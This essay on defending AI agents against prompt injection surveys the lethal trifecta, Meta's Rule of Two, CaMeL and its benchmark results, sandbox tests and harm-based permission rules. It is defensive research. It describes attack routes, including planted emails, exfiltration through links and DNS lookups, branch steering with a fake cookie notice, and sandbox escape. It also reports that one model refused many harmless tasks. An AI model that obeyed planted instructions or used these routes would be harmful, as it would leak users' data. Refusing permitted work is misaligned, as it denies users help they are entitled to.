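### Three properties that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can send an email that gets it to forward the user's password-reset messages to them. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Outside communication is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can leak data just by loading an image or showing the user a link whose web address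 contains the stolen text.

The trifecta is about theft, so it doesn't cover the inbox scenario, where the assistant hides a deadline without sending anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

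Marking an email as read changes something, so the inbox assistant has all three. Meta requires human approval, or another reliable check, for any agent that needs them all.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email agent in three ways. The last column below adds what an attacker could still do.

| What the owner restricts | How | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The agent reads mail only from trusted senders | An attack from a trusted sender's stolen account |
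| Private data and sensitive systems | The agent runs in a test environment | Actions inside the test environment |
| Changes and outside communication | The agent emails only trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | A misleading summary, or a harmful message to a trusted recipient |

Only the last setup suits someone who wants help with real mail from strangers. It would stop the assistant from marking the deadline email as read, but the assistant could still leave the deadline out of its summary. Meta treats misinformation in a reply as a less serious outcome that the rule doesn't address, but here the omission could do all the damage the attacker wanted.

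### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The Rule of Two gives an agent no way to read strangers' email, use private data and send replies without supervision. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tries to make that combination safe. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

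1. A planning model reads the request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A separate "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, and the program accepts only text in the format of an email address.
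4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from an untrusted email. Tags record where a value came from and who may see it.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It sends the message if the recipient is trusted, and otherwise can ask the user.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return a value, and the program has no step that forwards anything. The attacker could still get the model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier two-model design, the dual LLM pattern, had this flaw, which CaMeL's tags and policy check are meant to fix.

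The quarantined model's task is easier than the planner's, so the CaMeL paper suggests using a smaller model for it, possibly one that runs on the user's own computer. A minimum size for models that read untrusted text would flag this small model, although it has no tools to misuse.

### Security and task success under CaMeL

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialized agents, such as one for email and one for the calendar, and added a coordinating agent to instruct them. Each model faced 949 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks in each setup. The researchers configured no security policies, so the results show only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

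| Model | Attack success, without CaMeL | Attack success, with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks, without CaMeL | Ordinary tasks, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

CaMeL brought attack success close to zero on every model, but some models lost much more usefulness than others. GPT-5.5 completed about 85% as many tasks as it did without CaMeL, while GPT-4.1 and Flash-Lite completed about half as many. A more capable model therefore made the protected agent more useful but hardly any safer. Fable 5 scored low because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps associating the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, CaMeL lowered its task completion rate only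 from 91.1% to 84.4%.

The few attacks that still worked all passed from one agent to another. In one case, the coordinating agent copied text from a website into its instructions to the Slack agent, which treated the text as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending such text through a separate data channel. After that, no attack succeeded on any model, but success on ordinary tasks fell further, to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and 24.7% for GPT-4.1.

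Other figures for CaMeL's usefulness vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an early result in which CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the competing system completed 59.

These tests used a fixed set of attacks, so the absence of successful attacks doesn't prove much on its own. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it. The planning model writes the program before anyone opens the email, so an attacker can't add a tool call to the program by changing the email's wording.

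The same feature causes most of the failed tasks. A planner can't write a complete program for "do whatever my to-do list says" without reading the list. In Ma and colleagues' tests, standard attacks also worked best on requests like this, so CaMeL is least useful for some of the tasks that most need protection.

### Attacks that follow the plan

An attacker who can't add a step may still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner has to prepare for many situations it can't see. An average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

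Many of these plans included a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this, because the same kind of click might be used to log in, delete data or open a malicious page.

A program's choice of branch can also leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a program that takes one path if a private value is 1 and another if it isn't. An outsider who sees which path the program took learns whether the value is 1, even if the program never sends the value. A system that uses tags to track private data won't detect this leak if the tags don't also account for branches.

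### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. CaMeL is an example of one of these designs, code-then-execute.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
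|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing through planted text, but the agent can't summarize an email |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document misclassified |
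| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Change the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change the data that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Plant text in the results, since this pattern targets attacks in the user's prompt |

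They expect plan-based designs to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. The CaMeL results suggest a larger loss of usefulness, at least with weaker planning models.

Even with a fixed plan, replying to an attacker's email is risky. The email could get the assistant to look up confidential information and hide it in the reply using invisible characters. A careful user could read the draft, see nothing wrong and approve it. Even if the assistant can message only coworkers, a hijacked assistant could ask one of them to approve a security-sensitive action.

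### Planning for attacks that succeed

OpenAI compares the problem to customer service. A support worker who can issue refunds will meet customers who lie, and some of the lies will work. So the employer trains the worker and also uses software to limit the size of refunds.

ChatGPT has a similar safeguard, called Safe Url, designed to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and prompts the assistant to find another way.

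A simple formula shows how training and limits work together:

expected loss = n · p · H

The expected loss from attacks is the number of attacks times the success rate times the loss from each success. Suppose a shop's agent receives 200 fraudulent refund requests a year, and software caps each refund at $50. If 5% succeed, the shop loses up to $500. Better training that cuts the rate to 1% would reduce that to $100. Even if the measured success rate is badly wrong and every request succeeds, the cap limits the loss to $10,000.

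### A test with a model that never refuses

Red Hat (2026) tested how much protection remains when the model offers none. It ran OpenClaw on a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that could no longer refuse requests, and sent the agent 91 hostile prompts under each of three setups. The first had no controls, and the agent's commands ran in the same place as its passwords and keys. The second ran the commands in a separate sandbox without those secrets and with restricted network access. The third kept those controls and added a filter for injected prompts.

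The table gives attack success rates. A range covers several tests of the same kind.

| Attack | No controls | Sandbox and network limits | Filter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaining access to the server cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Disguising orders with an encoding | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
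| Corrupting the agent's memory or settings | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

The sandbox stopped credential theft whether or not the model attempted it, because the sandbox held no credentials the agent could read. It did little against attacks on the agent's memory, because the agent is supposed to write to that memory. The filter didn't reliably stop these attacks either, since a harmful request to remember something can look like an ordinary one.

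Red Hat sells the platform it tested, so it has a reason to present these controls favourably, though it did report where they failed. Each of the 15 kinds of test had only about six prompts, so one or two prompts could account for the higher rates in the last column. Red Hat also sent the prompts straight to the agent instead of hiding them in emails or web pages, so the test shows what the controls do after a model has accepted a harmful order, but not how often a model would accept a planted one.

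Even with a score of 0%, a sandbox can have gaps. Red Hat found that it could smuggle a file out by hiding its contents in requests to look up web addresses, and had to tighten the network rules. When a command failed, the model tried other options on its own. A more capable model might find such gaps more often after being hijacked, which would make a larger model more dangerous in a badly built sandbox. OpenClaw's documentation, quoted by Sophos, calls its sandbox "not a perfect security boundary".

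Limits on tool calls can also keep working when attackers adapt. Ma and colleagues compared five defences that had kept the success rate of standard attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini. Their adaptive attacks raised that rate against every defence except Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make.

### What these limits cost

Apart from lost usefulness, the main drawback is the demand on the user's attention. People who are repeatedly asked for approval learn to click "yes" without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Even experts have such lapses. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Some products are also moving away from constant approvals. Willison reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses auto mode by default on several plans, so it asks permission less often.

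Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, suggest reserving the strictest approval for the actions that matter most. An agent could list calendar events after a basic check, but it would need a quick confirmation to move a file based on untrusted data, and stronger approval to send email or money.

CaMeL also needs someone to write and maintain a policy for each tool, so a company with hundreds of tools could end up with hundreds of inconsistent rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model has to write code for results it can't see. At one to two seconds per extra model call, reading ten emails separately adds 10 to 20 seconds. Tallam and Miller based those speeds on GPT-4, and newer models may be faster.

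### Where the model's resistance still matters

Permission settings cannot ensure that a summary is truthful. An assistant that tells the user which emails are urgent has to read them, and an instruction planted in one can distort its answer. Such an instruction can also distort a reply that the assistant has permission to send. In these cases, protection depends on the model ignoring the instruction or the user noticing the result.

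Users also get fewer approval requests when the model resists injection. OpenAI says most attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because of the model's training, so Safe Url rarely has to interrupt the user. If warnings were more frequent, users might start to ignore them.

A model's resistance to prompt injection matters most when the agent has to choose its actions after reading untrusted content. If the owner can't set the plan in advance or remove the dangerous tools, that resistance is one of the few remaining defences.

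### Choosing permissions for three agents

A practical rule for limiting an agent can combine the possible harm with a measured attack success rate. The owner first checks whether strangers can write anything the agent reads. If they can't, planted instructions are a minor concern, though a sandbox still helps contain ordinary mistakes.

If they can, the owner identifies the worst action the agent's tools allow. OpenAI's examples for a browser agent include forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files. The owner then tests the agent with adaptive attacks and uses both the measured attack success rate and its upper limit.

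| Worst possible action | Upper limit below 1% | 1–10% | Above 10%, or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a misleading answer | Allow | Allow, with links to the original text | Don't rely on it for urgent matters |
| Making a change the owner can undo | Allow, with a log | Ask before each change | Remove the tool |
| Leaking data or doing permanent damage | Ask each time, with fixed limits | Allow only preset recipients or amounts, and ask each time | Remove the tool |

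The cut-offs are judgments, not research findings. A 1% limit still allows up to two hijacks for every 200 hostile emails, so an owner who could not tolerate that should choose a stricter limit. A change counts as reversible only if the owner is likely to notice it in time to undo it.

The next table compares this rule with a 300B threshold, which restricts models at or below that size and permits larger ones. The table uses attack success rates from the command-line tests by Nguyen and colleagues and, for Kimi K2, from the Arena's replay of successful attacks, in place of results from the owner's own tests.

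| Agent | Text from strangers? | Worst possible action | Attack success | 300B threshold | Harm-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B organizes notes its owner typed | No | Disorganizes a folder that has a backup | 10.4% | Restrict | Allow in a sandbox |
| Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, reads and answers all incoming email | Yes | Sends private email to an attacker | 30% | Permit | Remove the sending tool |
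| Llama-3.1-8B sorts incoming email and marks messages as read | Yes | Hides an urgent message | 22.0% | Restrict | Remove the mark-as-read tool |

The size threshold is too strict for the notes agent and too lenient for Kimi K2. OpenClaw's actual check is less rigid than this simple version because it accounts for a sandbox and disabled web tools.

Both rules restrict the Llama agent, but they differ in how the owner can lift the restriction. The size threshold requires a model with more than 300 billion parameters, while under the harm-based rule the owner could switch to an 8B model with better injection training and restore the tool with a log if new tests put the upper limit below 1%. The harm-based rule can also add restrictions when the model hasn't changed. If the owner of the notes agent starts saving web pages in the same folder, strangers can write some of what the agent reads,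 and it should lose its permission to change files until it passes a test.
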